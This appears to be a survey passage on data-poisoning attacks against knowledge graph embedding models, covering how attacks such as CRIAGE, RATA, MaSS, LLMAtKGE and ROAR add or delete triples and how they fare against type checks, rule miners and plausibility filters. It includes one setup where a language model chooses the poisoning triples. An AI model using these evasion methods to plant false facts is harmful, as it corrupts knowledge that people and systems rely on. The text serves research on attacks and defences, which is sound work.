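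Δt ≈ (1 − φ) · (H + φ(1 − φ) · zᵀz)⁻¹ · zᵀ

Here z is the vector the model computes from h′ and r′, the matrix H measures how strongly the existing facts constrain the tail's embedding, and φ is the probability the model already gives to the false triple. CRIAGE searches for the z that lowers the target's score most, and a second network converts it back into a head and a relation.

The factor 1 − φ shrinks as the model gives the false triple a higher probability. It is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. Training changes the vectors in proportion to the model's error, which is almost zero for a triple the model already rates as highly probable. The other terms also depend on z, so this factor alone doesn't determine the size of the shift, but it reduces the effect of a highly plausible triple.

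The triples CRIAGE found were correspondingly strange. To damage the prediction that the footballer Quincy Promes was born in Amsterdam, it generated a triple in which Amsterdam is the gender of a Polish district. To damage the prediction that Jalna District is in India, it generated one in which the United States had won India as a prize. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed that most of these additions work by changing the apparent type of the target triple's tail entity. An ordinary schema would reject both examples, so a type check would block the main way this attack works.

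The attack added one triple per target and lowered DistMult's HIT@1 on YAGO3-10 from 37% to 29.1% and ConvE's from 41.2% to 36.9%. Random false triples lowered these scores by 2.1 and 2.8 points, respectively. The attack did far more harm to the 100 correct predictions with the smallest margins, where it lowered DistMult's HIT@1 from 100% to 58%. Random triples lowered it to 87.6%.

A variant of CRIAGE was designed to raise the score of the false answer ranked just behind the true one, instead of lowering the true answer's score. On the full YAGO3-10 test set, this lowered DistMult's HIT@1 further, to 27.7%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explained that no existing facts support the false answer, so its score is easier to change.

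### How little one added triple does

In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) gave the attacker full knowledge of the model but allowed only one edit per target, which had to involve a triple that shares an entity with the target. Instance attribution traces a prediction back to the training examples behind it. They tried three ways to do this: comparing the vectors of two triples, comparing the gradients the two produce in training, and using influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were missing.

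The attacker finds the most influential triple, then either deletes it or adds a copy that replaces one of its two entities with the least similar entity in the graph. If (Ana, bornIn, Porto) is the main support for (Ana, citizenOf, Portugal), the attacker adds (Ana, bornIn, X), where X is the entity whose vector least resembles Porto's. X is unlikely to be a city, and even if it were, the limit of one birthplace per person would block the triple.

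Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four models on WN18RR and FB15k-237, later benchmarks drawn from WordNet and Freebase. For each model they picked 100 targets that it ranked first, so MRR started at 1. On WN18RR, the best version of their attack lowered it to 0.89 for DistMult, 0.86 for ComplEx and 0.88 for ConvE. Under the same rules, with one added triple per target, two attacks from 2019, CRIAGE and the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues, lowered DistMult's MRR only to 0.98, compared with 0.99 for a random triple. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that random sampling of candidates had weakened the direct attack.

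Much of the apparently greater damage on FB15k-237 probably comes from how the targets were chosen. The attack lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.61, but adding one random triple per target, anywhere in the graph, lowered it to 0.66. A hundred random triples among 272,115 should have little effect. However, all the targets started in first place, so retraining could only worsen their ranks or leave them unchanged. If that explains the drop to 0.66, the attack caused only the further drop of 0.05.

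Deleting triples was much more effective than adding them. Removing one well-chosen triple per target reduced DistMult's MRR on WN18RR from 1 to 0.25, and checking the form of new triples doesn't prevent such deletions.

### Plausibility as a budget

Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, objected that earlier attackers had ignored the risk of exposure. A moderator already has a simple defence, they argued, which is to score each new triple with the embedding model in use. They defined the risk of adding a triple as 1 minus its plausibility score and gave the attacker a budget:

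```
maximise     s_F(f*) − s_F∪D(f*)
subject to   ρ(D) ≤ budget
```

F is the graph, D is the set of added triples, f* is the target, and s is the plausibility score from a model trained on the graph named in the subscript. ρ(D) is the total risk. The attack allows no deletions because earlier work on ordinary graphs found them easy to detect. Using s puts a plausibility check inside the attacker's search, much as Koh and colleagues did with their data filters.

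The program, RATA, learns by trial and error to build a sequence of false triples, using separate neural networks to choose each triple's head, relation and tail. On FB15k, choosing them separately leaves about 31,000 options per triple instead of roughly 300 billion combinations. RATA can query plausibility scores but doesn't need the model's parameters. At the end of the sequence, it receives a reward equal to the fall in the target's score multiplied by (1 − 1/T + ε), where T is the sequence's length and ε is a small constant. Longer sequences therefore get a larger reward for the same fall in score, and under a fixed budget they have to consist of safer triples.

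Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, risks add up and the budget is 1. RATA could then add two triples that score 0.5 each, or ten that score 0.9 each. A validator with a cutoff of 0.8 would reject the two but accept all ten. The budget is still looser than a cutoff, because RATA could use most of it on one very implausible triple.

If the score is the model's probability φ, each triple's risk equals the factor 1 − φ in the CRIAGE estimate, so the two plans have the same total of these factors. Roughly, an attacker restricted to plausible triples can make up for their weaker effect by adding more of them or aiming them better.

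Banerjee and colleagues tested RATA on FB15k and WN18 against Zhang and colleagues' direct attack and, for DistMult, against CRIAGE. They reported state-of-the-art damage at a fraction of the risk. This is good evidence that an attacker can add plausible triples and still match older methods, but weaker evidence about how much staying plausible weakens an attack, because the competing attacks differ from RATA in their whole design, not just in the plausibility constraint.

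### Plausible premises for a false conclusion

*MaSS* (2023) presents an attack that aims to make a model predict one particular falsehood when the attacker can't see the model. The attacker adds triples that complete an indicative path, a chain of facts that leads from the target triple's head to its tail and suggests the relation between them. In the toy graph, Ben's false birthplace in Lyon completes such a path to France, and a model that has learned from other people's birthplaces may then falsely predict that Ben is a citizen of France. Attacks that use mined rules and inference patterns exploit the same kind of regularity.

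The theoretical result in *MaSS* is that, without access to the model, the attack success rate depends on the plausibility of the triples on the path. Some arithmetic with TransE shows why this is reasonable, though it is an illustration and not the theorem itself. The three vectors on the right below add up to the one on the left, so their lengths set a limit on its length:

```
‖Ben + citizenOf − France‖  ≤  ‖Ben + bornIn − Lyon‖
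                             + ‖Lyon + cityIn − France‖
                             + ‖citizenOf − bornIn − cityIn‖
```

The first two lengths on the right are the plausibility scores of the path's triples without their minus signs. The third, which the attacker has little control over, measures how well "born in a city of" can substitute for "citizen of" across the graph. Suppose that after retraining both triples score −0.1 and the third length is 0.1. The false citizenship must then score at least −0.3, which clears a cutoff of −0.5. If the birthplace triple fits badly and scores −1.5, the guaranteed minimum drops to −1.7, which is too low to ensure that the false citizenship clears the cutoff.

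Such an attack works partly because its triples are plausible. The attacker doesn't know the victim's vectors, so the best choice is a path whose triples almost any model of the graph would learn. Those triples are also the most likely to pass a plausibility validator, and most will probably be type-correct too.

This result is compatible with the CRIAGE estimate. To demote a true fact, the attacker has to move an entity's embedding away from the position its other facts support, and only a surprising triple moves it far. Promoting a false fact requires the model to learn the added premises and infer the false fact from them. Plausibility presumably helps only up to a point, because if the model already gave every triple on the path a near-certain score, adding them would barely change it. The most useful triples for promotion are ones the model doesn't yet predict but can easily learn.

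*MaSS* imposes semantic constraints on the path it searches for and tries to leave the model's other predictions unchanged. In tests on six embedding models, the attack was effective without access to the models. Of the attacks on embeddings discussed here, it most strongly supports the view that attackers can use a check as a template, since the attacker would look for plausible triples even if nobody were checking.

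### Letting a language model choose the triple

Language models give attackers another way to find false triples that make sense. PLM-Attack, by Yang and colleagues, encodes the text of triples with a pretrained language model and uses random walks to capture the graph's structure. It identifies influential triples without access to the victim's parameters. *LLMAtKGE* adopts the same conditions, with one edit per target, and uses a language model that can explain its choices.

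In this attack, a language model chooses from a list of candidates, which filters shorten first because a whole graph won't fit in a prompt. When the attack adds a triple, the candidates are well-connected entities within three steps of the target, excluding its immediate neighbours. The model picks one of them to replace an entity in a triple that supports the target.

In one example from WordNet, the attack targets a link that records "feverish" and "pyrexia", the medical noun for fever, as derivationally related forms. The possible replacements for "pyrexia" included "order", "illumination", "flaw" and "unfitness". The language model chose "unfitness" on the grounds that it relates to being unwell but goes with a different adjective, "unfit". The model looked for nouns with an adjective form, in effect a rough type check, although no schema required one.

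This is the reverse of Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, which swaps in the most dissimilar entity. *LLMAtKGE* tested both kinds of attack on the same targets. The table shows MRR after one addition per target. MRR starts at 1, and lower figures mean more damage.

| Graph and model | Random entity | Influence function, most dissimilar entity | Language model, related entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
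| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The related entity did more damage in five cases and less in two, with one tie. The attacks also differ in how they choose the triple to copy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of closeness in meaning. Still, if sensible substitutions were much weaker than absurd ones, the last column should show less damage than it does.

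Neither attack was very effective in absolute terms. In half of the cases, the language model's choice beat a random entity by at most 0.01 or did slightly worse. An attack based on mined rules did better than both on WN18RR against DistMult and ComplEx, at 0.86 and 0.82. When the language model instead chose triples to delete, DistMult's MRR on WN18RR fell to 0.21.

### Random edits across a whole graph

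The largest of these studies, *When Confidence Turns Against You* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), examines untargeted attacks. It tests which of a graph's existing triples an attacker should overwrite to do the most harm to link prediction overall, using 9,792 experiments with eight embedding models and five graphs, including FB15k-237 and WN18RR.

They assumed an attacker who can get plausibility scores from the system but knows nothing about its internals. They trained a surrogate model to imitate those scores, used it to score every training triple, and sorted the triples into ten equal bins from least to most plausible. They then picked triples at random from one bin, up to 2%, 4% or 6% of the training set, and replaced the head, relation or tail of each with a random alternative. For the baseline, they made the same kind of replacement in triples drawn from the whole graph.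 They repeated each setting with six random seeds.

Overwriting the most plausible triples did not consistently do the most damage. In the denser graphs, most of the damage came from overwriting triples in the middle and upper plausibility bins, just short of the top. Memariani and colleagues suggest that many other facts support the top triples, so losing any one of them has little effect on the model. In the sparser graphs, overwriting triples in lower bins often did more damage. WN18RR has only about two triples per entity, so even a poorly fitting triple may be a large part of the model's information about an entity.

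At 2% of triples, the best bin lowered the MRR of the model TransH by 10.5% on KINSHIP, a small graph of family ties, compared with 3.2% for the baseline. The largest drop was 44.5%, for the model DualE on WN18RR at 6%, compared with 30.9% for the baseline. These comparisons somewhat overstate the attack's advantage, because they set the best of ten bins against a single baseline. Memariani and colleagues also tested each bin for significance, and in the denser graphs the significant drops were concentrated in the upper bins.

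All these plausibility scores are for the true triples that the attacker removes. The false replacements use names already in the graph but needn't make sense. A type check would catch many of them, as it does other random errors, and the experiments don't show how much damage the rest would do. Each edit also deletes a true triple, so part of the harm comes from losing good information, whatever the attacker puts in its place.

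### What "stealthy" has meant

The word "stealthy" covers several different properties in this literature, and passing a validator is only occasionally one of them.

| Attack | Size of the attack | Constraint on the false triples | Reason to expect it to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, direct | 6 or 8 additions per target | Share the target's entity | Few edits |
| Zhang and colleagues, indirect | 20 or 60 additions per target | Lie on a path to the target | Distance from the target |
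| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | 1 addition per target | Keep the target's tail | None offered |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 1 addition per target | Share an entity with the target | None offered |
| Banerjee and colleagues | As many as the risk budget allows | Limited total implausibility | High plausibility scores |
| *MaSS* | Enough to complete a path | Semantic constraints | Other predictions unchanged |
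| *LLMAtKGE* | 1 addition per target | Use an entity near the target | Few edits |
| Memariani and colleagues | 2% to 6% of training triples | Use existing names | Small share of the graph |

Making few edits helps an attacker evade human reviewers more than automated checks. Sharma and colleagues say attackers usually try to make as few edits as possible. If an attacker adds 100 triples to FB15k-237, a reviewer who reads 100 triples at random has about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. At the 2% level that Memariani and colleagues used, which is about 5,400 triples, the chance is about 87%. The number of added triples makes no difference to a validator that screens every triple.

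If an attack leaves accuracy elsewhere unchanged, an operator who watches the model's overall performance will see no warning. Unchanged accuracy is little evidence that the false triples are plausible, however, because a graph can lose its meaning without any fall in performance. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman et al., 2021) altered graphs that other models draw on for facts, and those models' performance held steady while the graphs moved far from their original meaning and structure.

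A high plausibility score is the closest measure to passing a real validator, but the timing of the check matters. Banerjee and colleagues calculated risk with a model trained on the clean graph, which suits a moderator who screens triples before they enter. A check after retraining differs because the model has already learned from the false triples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted a random false triple next to each of 100 true ones, retrained DistMult and tried to pick out the false triple from among the true one's neighbours. Picking the lowest-scoring neighbour found it 16% of the time when both the head and the relation were random and 26% when only the head was, compared with 19.7% for guessing. Picking the neighbour with the least influence on the true triple found it 42% and 55% of the time, respectively. These false triples were random rather than designed to score well.

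Type constraints are the least tested part of this question. Zhang, Pezeshkpour, Bhardwaj, Memariani and their colleagues set none, so their results can't show how much an attack weakens when its triples have to be type-correct. The loss could be large for CRIAGE, since most of its triples worked by confusing types, and close to nothing for an attack built on plausible paths. Memariani and colleagues propose as future work that the attacker replace each deleted triple with a false one that scores highly. Comparing that version with the random one, on the same graphs and with the same budgets, would directly measure how much plausibility weakens or strengthens the attack.

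## Do logical rules expose false triples or help them spread?

Attacks like *MaSS*, which promote a false fact through plausible premises, depend on regularities in the graph that a rule miner can also extract. An attacker may therefore be using the same rules that an operator uses to find contradictory triples. The attacker looks for false triples that satisfy a rule's body, so that the rule, or a model that has learned the same pattern, infers the false conclusion.

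### One rule, two uses

The birthplace rule in the toy graph derives citizenships, but it can't reject any by itself, since a person may have two. To detect errors with it, the operator needs a version that describes a conflict:

bornIn(x, c) ∧ cityIn(c, y) ∧ citizenOf(x, z) ∧ y ≠ z ⇒ flag (x, citizenOf, z)

Some programs mine both types of rule. *Ruleformer* (2022) describes RuDiK as learning positive rules that infer new facts and negative rules that help detect erroneous triples. Such tools are needed for graphs like NELL, which was built automatically. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of NELL's triples, roughly 600,000, are wrong.

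In the enlarged toy graph, the conflict rule flags (Ana, citizenOf, France), but it also flags the one person whose recorded citizenship differs from their country of birth, who may have emigrated.

Once the attacker has added (Ben, bornIn, Lyon), the conflict rule flags the true triple (Ben, citizenOf, Portugal), while the birthplace rule derives the false triple (Ben, citizenOf, France). If the operator also has a rule that citizens of a country can vote there, the program then derives (Ben, canVoteIn, France), which brings the number of false triples in the graph to three.

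### Decoys that nobody submits

*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an attack on embeddings. The attacker wants to lower the model's ranking of a true but unrecorded triple, such as (Ana, citizenOf, Portugal). The attacker picks a false competitor, called a decoy, such as (Ana, citizenOf, France), and adds other triples that make the model score the decoy higher.

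The attacker never adds the decoy itself. The experiments omitted it for measurement reasons, because a filtered ranking ignores any triple already in the data. Omitting it would also help the attacker get past validators, since the conflict rule would flag (Ana, citizenOf, France) only if somebody submitted it.

The attack uses three patterns, with the decoy as the conclusion and the attacker's triples as the premises:

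```
symmetry      (x, r, y)                  ⇒  (y, r, x)
inversion     (x, rᵢ, y)                 ⇒  (y, r, x)
composition   (x, r₁, z) ∧ (z, r₂, y)    ⇒  (x, r, y)
```

Marriage is symmetric, "owns" and "is owned by" are inverses, and the birthplace rule is a composition. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and proceeds in up to three steps:

1. Find the relations. In TransE, two relations compose into citizenOf if their vectors add up to roughly the vector for citizenOf, and two relations are inverses if their vectors add up to roughly zero. In models that multiply vectors, products take the place of sums. Symmetry doesn't need this step.
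2. Choose the decoy. One method takes the false answer ranked just below the true one, because a small push may be enough to reverse them. Another takes the entity whose vector is least like the true answer's. A third looks for a decoy that breaks the pattern, meaning that the model finds the premises plausible but not the conclusion.
3. For a composition, choose the entity in the middle.

The toy graph needs a few more vectors to show a composition. Let Porto be (3.2, −0.1), cityIn (−2, 1.1) and bornIn (2, −0.1), and let two more relations, livesIn and worksIn, have the same vector as bornIn. Adding bornIn and cityIn gives (0, 1), which equals citizenOf, so the model has learned the birthplace rule. Ana's recorded birth in Porto puts her at (1.2, 0). Ana plus citizenOf is then (1.2, 1), which is Portugal, so the true triple scores 0. France comes second with about −0.22 and becomes the decoy.

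The attacker adds (Ana, livesIn, Lyon), which completes the path to France because the graph already has (Lyon, cityIn, France). The new triple fits best with Ana at (1, 0.1). If retraining moves only Ana, and only halfway there, France and Portugal both score about −0.11. Adding a second false triple, (Ana, worksIn, Lyon), raises France's score to −0.07 and lowers Portugal's to −0.15.

Both false triples are type-correct, and neither breaks the limit of one birthplace per person. They are rule-consistent because they contradict none of the graph's rules. Two were needed because Ana's true birthplace counteracted the first.

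### How well the patterns worked

The targets were test triples that the model already ranked in its top ten. WN18RR had between 1,195 and 1,369 of these, depending on the model. The baselines were random additions, CRIAGE, and the direct attack by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives MRR on WN18RR after the best version of each attack.

| Model | No attack | Random, near the target | Direct attack | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
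|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The symmetry attack was far more effective than the others on three of the four models, but a type check would often stop it. To promote (Ana, citizenOf, France), the attacker adds (France, citizenOf, Ana), which makes a country a citizen of a person. DistMult gives both triples the same score because it multiplies the vectors, and the order doesn't change the result, but a schema check can distinguish them. The reversed triple passes a type check only if the relation links things of the same class, as marriage does, and it follows a genuine rule only if the relation is symmetric.

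Composition is the pattern closest to the birthplace rule, and it worked poorly as an attack. On FB15k-237 it did no better than adding random triples near the target for ComplEx, ConvE or TransE. On WN18RR it even raised TransE's MRR on the true triples from 0.36 to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys had risen too. They attribute this to WN18RR having no compositions, so that TransE learned a new pattern from the added triples and its predictions improved generally.

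It would be tempting to conclude that rule-following attacks are weak, but the design of the third step is a good reason not to. For each possible middle entity, the attacker computes a "soft truth" score for the whole implication. With φ for the probability that the model gives a triple, the published formula rearranges to

soft truth = 1 − φ(premise 1) · φ(premise 2) · (1 − φ(decoy))

and the attacker takes the middle entity with the highest value. The decoy is already fixed, so the highest value goes to the *least* plausible premises. Logicians will recognise the problem: an implication with a false premise counts as true. Say the decoy has probability 0.3. If the two premises through Lyon have a joint probability of 0.8, the score is 0.44. If the premises through the river Douro have a joint probability of 0.1, the score is 0.93, and the attacker has Ana living in a river. Bhardwaj and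 colleagues did suspect that this step needed improvement. An attack that chose sensible premises, as *MaSS* does, might have done much better.

The inversion results also suggest that the attack works only if the graph contains the pattern it exploits. WN18RR and FB15k-237 have no inverse relations because their creators removed them. On WN18, which still has them, inversion was the most damaging attack on ComplEx, lowering MRR from 0.99 to 0.84, while the direct attack lowered it to 0.97.

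### Using a rule to find the triple that matters

Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used rules in the opposite direction, to find the triples that support a true prediction. Their attacker can read the training data but not the model. The rule miner AnyBURL runs for 100 seconds to learn rules with one or two conditions. The attacker then uses abduction, the search for facts that would best explain a conclusion. From the rules that predict the target, the attacker picks the one with the highest confidence and takes the triples that satisfy its conditions as the explanation.

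In one of their examples, which closely resembles the toy rule, the model predicted that Miyuki Sawashiro has Japanese nationality. The explanation, based on a rule with a confidence of 0.76, was that she was born in Tokyo and Tokyo is in Japan.

To suppress the prediction, the attacker deletes a triple from the explanation, choosing at random if there are two. To attack by addition, the attacker adds a copy of that triple with one entity replaced by a random one that the graph never uses in that position with that relation. For Ana's citizenship, the explanation includes (Porto, cityIn, Portugal), and a possible addition is (Ben, cityIn, Portugal). Betz and colleagues call the result a "senseless statement". The attack uses rules to choose which triple to alter, but the triple it adds follows no rule, and a type check should reject most such additions.

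They compared it with the instance-attribution attacks, the direct attack, random edits and simple retraining, with 100 targets that each model ranked first and averages over five runs. These are the MRR figures for DistMult, starting from 1:

| | WN18RR, deletion | WN18RR, addition | FB15k-237, deletion | FB15k-237, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.865 | 0.870 |
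| Random edit near the target | 0.916 | 0.995 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| Best earlier attack | 0.237 | 0.890 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Rule-based attack | 0.244 | 0.876 | 0.822 | 0.843 |

So an attacker with no access to the model did about as well as attackers with full access. The rules also explain why the two graphs differ so much. Many WN18RR targets lose almost all their support when the attacker deletes one triple, the same fact stated in reverse. Sawashiro's nationality has other support, because FB15k-237 also records that she lives in Tokyo and is a Japanese voice actor.

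Betz and colleagues also found a fault in how earlier work had measured damage. After an attack, the evaluators removed the deleted triples and most of the test triples from the filter that stops other true answers from counting as errors. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, this change alone lowered MRR from 1 to 0.756 without an attack, and MRR was 0.619 with one. This probably accounts for some of the damage that random additions seemed to do to FB15k-237 in the instance-attribution study. *LLMAtKGE* later reported 0.67 for the rule-based addition attack on DistMult and 0.66 for random additions on the same graph, so it may have kept the older filter. These scores are mainly useful for comparisons within a single study.

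Later tests also show that a single deletion does little in a dense graph. In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) ran the AnyBURL method against ComplEx on 50 top-ranked triples from FB15k-237, and 86% stayed in first place. In *eXpath*, Sun, Shi and Tong (2025) allowed longer rules and up to four deletions per target. On the two Freebase graphs, the average loss of MRR was 87.7% greater with four deletions than with one.

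### Damaging the rules themselves

In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) aimed to lower a model's overall accuracy without seeing the model or the test questions. They first mined rules with NCRL, a neural rule learner.

To choose which triples to delete, the attacker kept the 50 most trusted rules for each relation and scored each triple based on the confidence of the rules that correctly predict it. The attacker then deleted the triples with the highest scores. In the toy graph, these would be the six citizenships that match a birthplace, and deleting them would leave the birthplace rule with no support.

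For addition, they took the ten *least* trusted rules for each relation and corrupted them further, by replacing one relation in the body with another that tends to occur on the same entities. Applying the corrupted rules to the graph generates false triples. A corrupted birthplace rule might read

worksIn(x, c) ∧ cityIn(c, y) ⇒ citizenOf(x, y)

and it would make everybody who works in Lyon a French citizen. Zhao and colleagues wanted triples with as little plausibility as possible, yet a triple like this one is perfectly type-correct.

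The baselines included random edits, the instance-attribution attacks and Bhardwaj and colleagues' composition attack. The budget was 10% of the training triples, or about 8,700 on WN18RR. The table shows HIT@10 on that graph, in per cent, after triples were added. RNNLogic and NCRL predict from learned rules, and R-GCN is a neural network that passes information between neighbouring entities.

| Model | No attack | Random | Composition | Corrupted rules |
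|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.90 | 47.13 | 48.85 | 43.17 |
| DistMult | 52.94 | 51.55 | 51.50 | 47.65 |
| R-GCN | 42.49 | 41.80 | 42.36 | 42.69 |
| RNNLogic | 52.49 | 50.03 | 52.05 | 42.73 |
| NCRL | 60.91 | 53.00 | 50.03 | 43.65 |

The rule learners' scores fell the most, and R-GCN's did not fall at all. Deletion affected the models differently, lowering RNNLogic from 52.49% to 36.34% but leaving NCRL at 61.07%, slightly above its starting score.

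In the table, breaking rules works much better than obeying them, but this is weak evidence about how a composition attack built for the purpose would perform. The composition attack needs a model and a list of targets, so Zhao and colleagues had to adapt it. They gave it TransE, the model on which it had backfired before, and a random sample of training triples as targets.

Their ablations include a better-controlled result, which shows that the attack worked when its false rules fit the graph's structure. When they replaced the relation in a rule with a related one, the added triples lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR from 39.31% to 24.43%. MRR barely changed, at 39.85%, when they chose the replacement at random. A random replacement often produces a rule whose body nothing in the graph can satisfy, such as one that requires a place to have a job.

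Only some of these attacks would get past a rule check on new triples:

| Attack | Effect on the graph's rules | Are the added triples rule-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Supplies premises for a rule | Yes, if they break no limit |
| Symmetry | Assumes that the relation is symmetric | Only where it is |
| Betz and colleagues, addition | Uses a rule to choose the triple to imitate | Not by design |
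| Zhao and colleagues, addition | Follows corrupted rules | Only by chance |
| Either deletion attack | Removes a rule's premises or its correct predictions | Adds no triples |

*MaSS* belongs with the composition attack because, as Sharma and colleagues describe it, its paths respect the classes each relation allows. The attacks in *RAG Safety* that complete a path from a question to a wrong answer also belong with the composition attack.

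### Do mined rules inherit the poison?

When an operator mines rules from the current graph, the attacker's triples help shape the rules used to check them. Zhao and colleagues examined this by mining rules again after the attack. For some relations, including "hypernym" in WN18RR, they attributed the model's drop in performance to false rules it had learned with high confidence. Rules for "profession" in FB15k-237 broke down, and predictions for that relation got much worse.

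Adding triples to a graph changes which rules a miner finds, even when the triples aren't meant to deceive. *Improving rule mining via embedding-based link prediction* (2024) added an embedding model's highest-scoring new triples to several graphs before mining them. New rules appeared in nearly every case, and some old ones disappeared.

To raise a bad rule's confidence to c, an attacker has to add about cn − s false triples that satisfy the rule's head, where n is the number of pairs that satisfy its body and s is the number of those that already satisfy its head. If 40 people work in a city with a known country, and only two have the matching citizenship, the rule's confidence is 0.05. Two false citizenships raise it to 0.1, AMIE's default threshold. With 100,000 such people and the same starting confidence, the attacker needs 5,000. Faking a rule therefore takes few false triples when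 the relation is rare and many when it is common, which fits the very large budget that Zhao and colleagues used.

An attacker can also weaken a good rule with a few false triples. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026) notes that AMIE scores rules by PCA confidence. This measure leaves out only people with no recorded citizenship. If the attacker gives Ana a French citizenship, the birthplace rule's correct prediction of Portugal becomes a counterexample. Doing this to all three people with no recorded citizenship lowers the rule's PCA confidence from 6/7 to 6/10. Its standard confidence stays at 0.6 because that measure had already counted all three as failures.

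Detectors without explicit rules can have the same weakness. *Anomaly Detection and Classification in Knowledge Graphs* (Senaratne, Christen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEKA, which lists the other paths of up to two steps between a triple's head and tail and looks for triples with an unusual set of paths. If an attacker adds (Ben, citizenOf, France) alone, it has no such path, but if the attacker also adds (Ben, bornIn, Lyon), the citizenship triple has the same birthplace path as genuine ones and looks more normal.

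An operator can use rules that the attacker had no chance to influence, either because an expert wrote them or because the operator mined them earlier. If the birthplace rule is fixed in advance, the three false citizenships can't lower its confidence, and the conflict rule flags all of them. The operator could also apply fixed rules to a model's predictions as well as to new triples, which would catch the decoy about Ana when the model produced it.

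However, keeping a rule unchanged doesn't protect the facts it is applied to. A rule that an expert wrote ten years ago will still predict that Ben is French if somebody adds a false triple giving Lyon as his birthplace, and it will predict nothing about Ana if somebody deletes hers. Relying on an earlier copy of the graph also requires that copy to be clean, which is hard to ensure for a graph like NELL.

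### The missing test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a rule-based detector against an attacker who designs triples around its rules. The nearest is *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence against theft called AURA. It lets the owner of a graph fill it with plausible falsehoods that only the owner's key can identify. A thief who tries to clean the stolen copy is in the position of an operator facing a careful attacker. The cleaning methods tested in the paper, including SEKA, left 80.2% of the false material in place.

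A path-based detector would have very little evidence against some of AURA's falsehoods. For these, a language model invents an entity that resembles a real one, and the program copies all of the real entity's triples to it, so the two have much the same paths. AURA's other falsehoods are false links that an embedding model scores highly, and a simple rule could expose some of them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a film has two release years, 1997 and 2005. A limit of one per film would reveal the conflict, though not which year is false. But AURA doesn't use rules to choose its falsehoods, so the result is only indirect evidence about an attacker who does.

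Newer detectors separate the evidence from the triples being checked. *SERAG* (2026) combines the text of a fact with its fit to the surrounding graph, and measures that fit on a graph that excludes the validation and test facts. A false triple in the test set therefore can't count as evidence for itself or its neighbours, but this doesn't protect against false triples already in the training data.

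## Can plausibility filters remove false triples built to score well?

A plausibility filter scores every triple in a graph with an embedding model and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. It needs no rules and no record of where a triple came from. But attackers can train embedding models too, and some use them to find false triples that score well. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presents one such attack, ROAR, and tests a filter that uses ROAR's own scoring formula.

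### Queries with several steps

ROAR targets systems that answer complex logical queries, which combine several conditions and may pass through entities the user can't name. In one example, a security analyst asks how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox, a software package, and launches DDoS attacks, which flood a server with traffic. BusyBox and DDoS are the query's anchors, the entities specified in it. The malware is unknown, and the mitigation is the answer.

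Looking up matching triples fails if one of them is missing, so the system works with vectors instead. Starting from each anchor, it applies a learned operator for the relation to find the area where the malware should lie. Another operator finds where the two areas overlap. The system then applies the operator for "mitigate-by" and returns the entities closest to the result.

A simpler query on the toy graph asks for the country of Ana's birthplace. The system starts at Ana's position in the composition attack, (1.2, 0), adds the vectors for bornIn and cityIn, and arrives at Portugal.

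### How ROAR chooses its false triples

The attacker picks a pattern, such as all queries about vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, and one answer they want the system to give to all of them. The attacker has a surrogate graph with only part of the real graph's triples, by default 70% for the computer threat graph and 50% for the others. The attacker knows the type of embedding, but not the network's design or the queries used in training.

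After training a system on the surrogate, the attacker looks for vectors that would produce the wrong answers. Only the anchors and their neighbours may move. The program minimises

```
mean over target queries of   Δ(query vector, attacker's answer)
+ λ · mean over other queries of   Δ(query vector, correct answer)
```

where Δ is distance and λ sets how much the attacker cares about leaving other answers alone.

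An attacker can't write vectors into someone else's system, so the next step is to find triples that would make training produce similar ones. For each entity v that moved, the program tries every relation r and every entity v′ outside that group. It keeps a candidate only if r already links entities from the same two categories. For example, (DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot) is allowed because launch-by links attacks to malware. The program then computes a fitness score:

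fit(v, r, v′) = −Δ(ψᵣ(φᵥ), φᵥ′)

Here φ is an entity's vector and ψᵣ is the operator for the relation. In TransE, the formula is −‖h + r − t‖. The attacker adds the 100 candidates with the highest fitness.

These triples have plausible types and high scores, but the attacker calculates the scores with the moved vectors. Suppose the attacker wants the system to name France as Ana's country of citizenship. Moving Ana's vector to (1, 0.1) achieves that. The triple (Ana, livesIn, Lyon) then has a perfect fitness score of 0, but it scores only −0.22 with her original vector.

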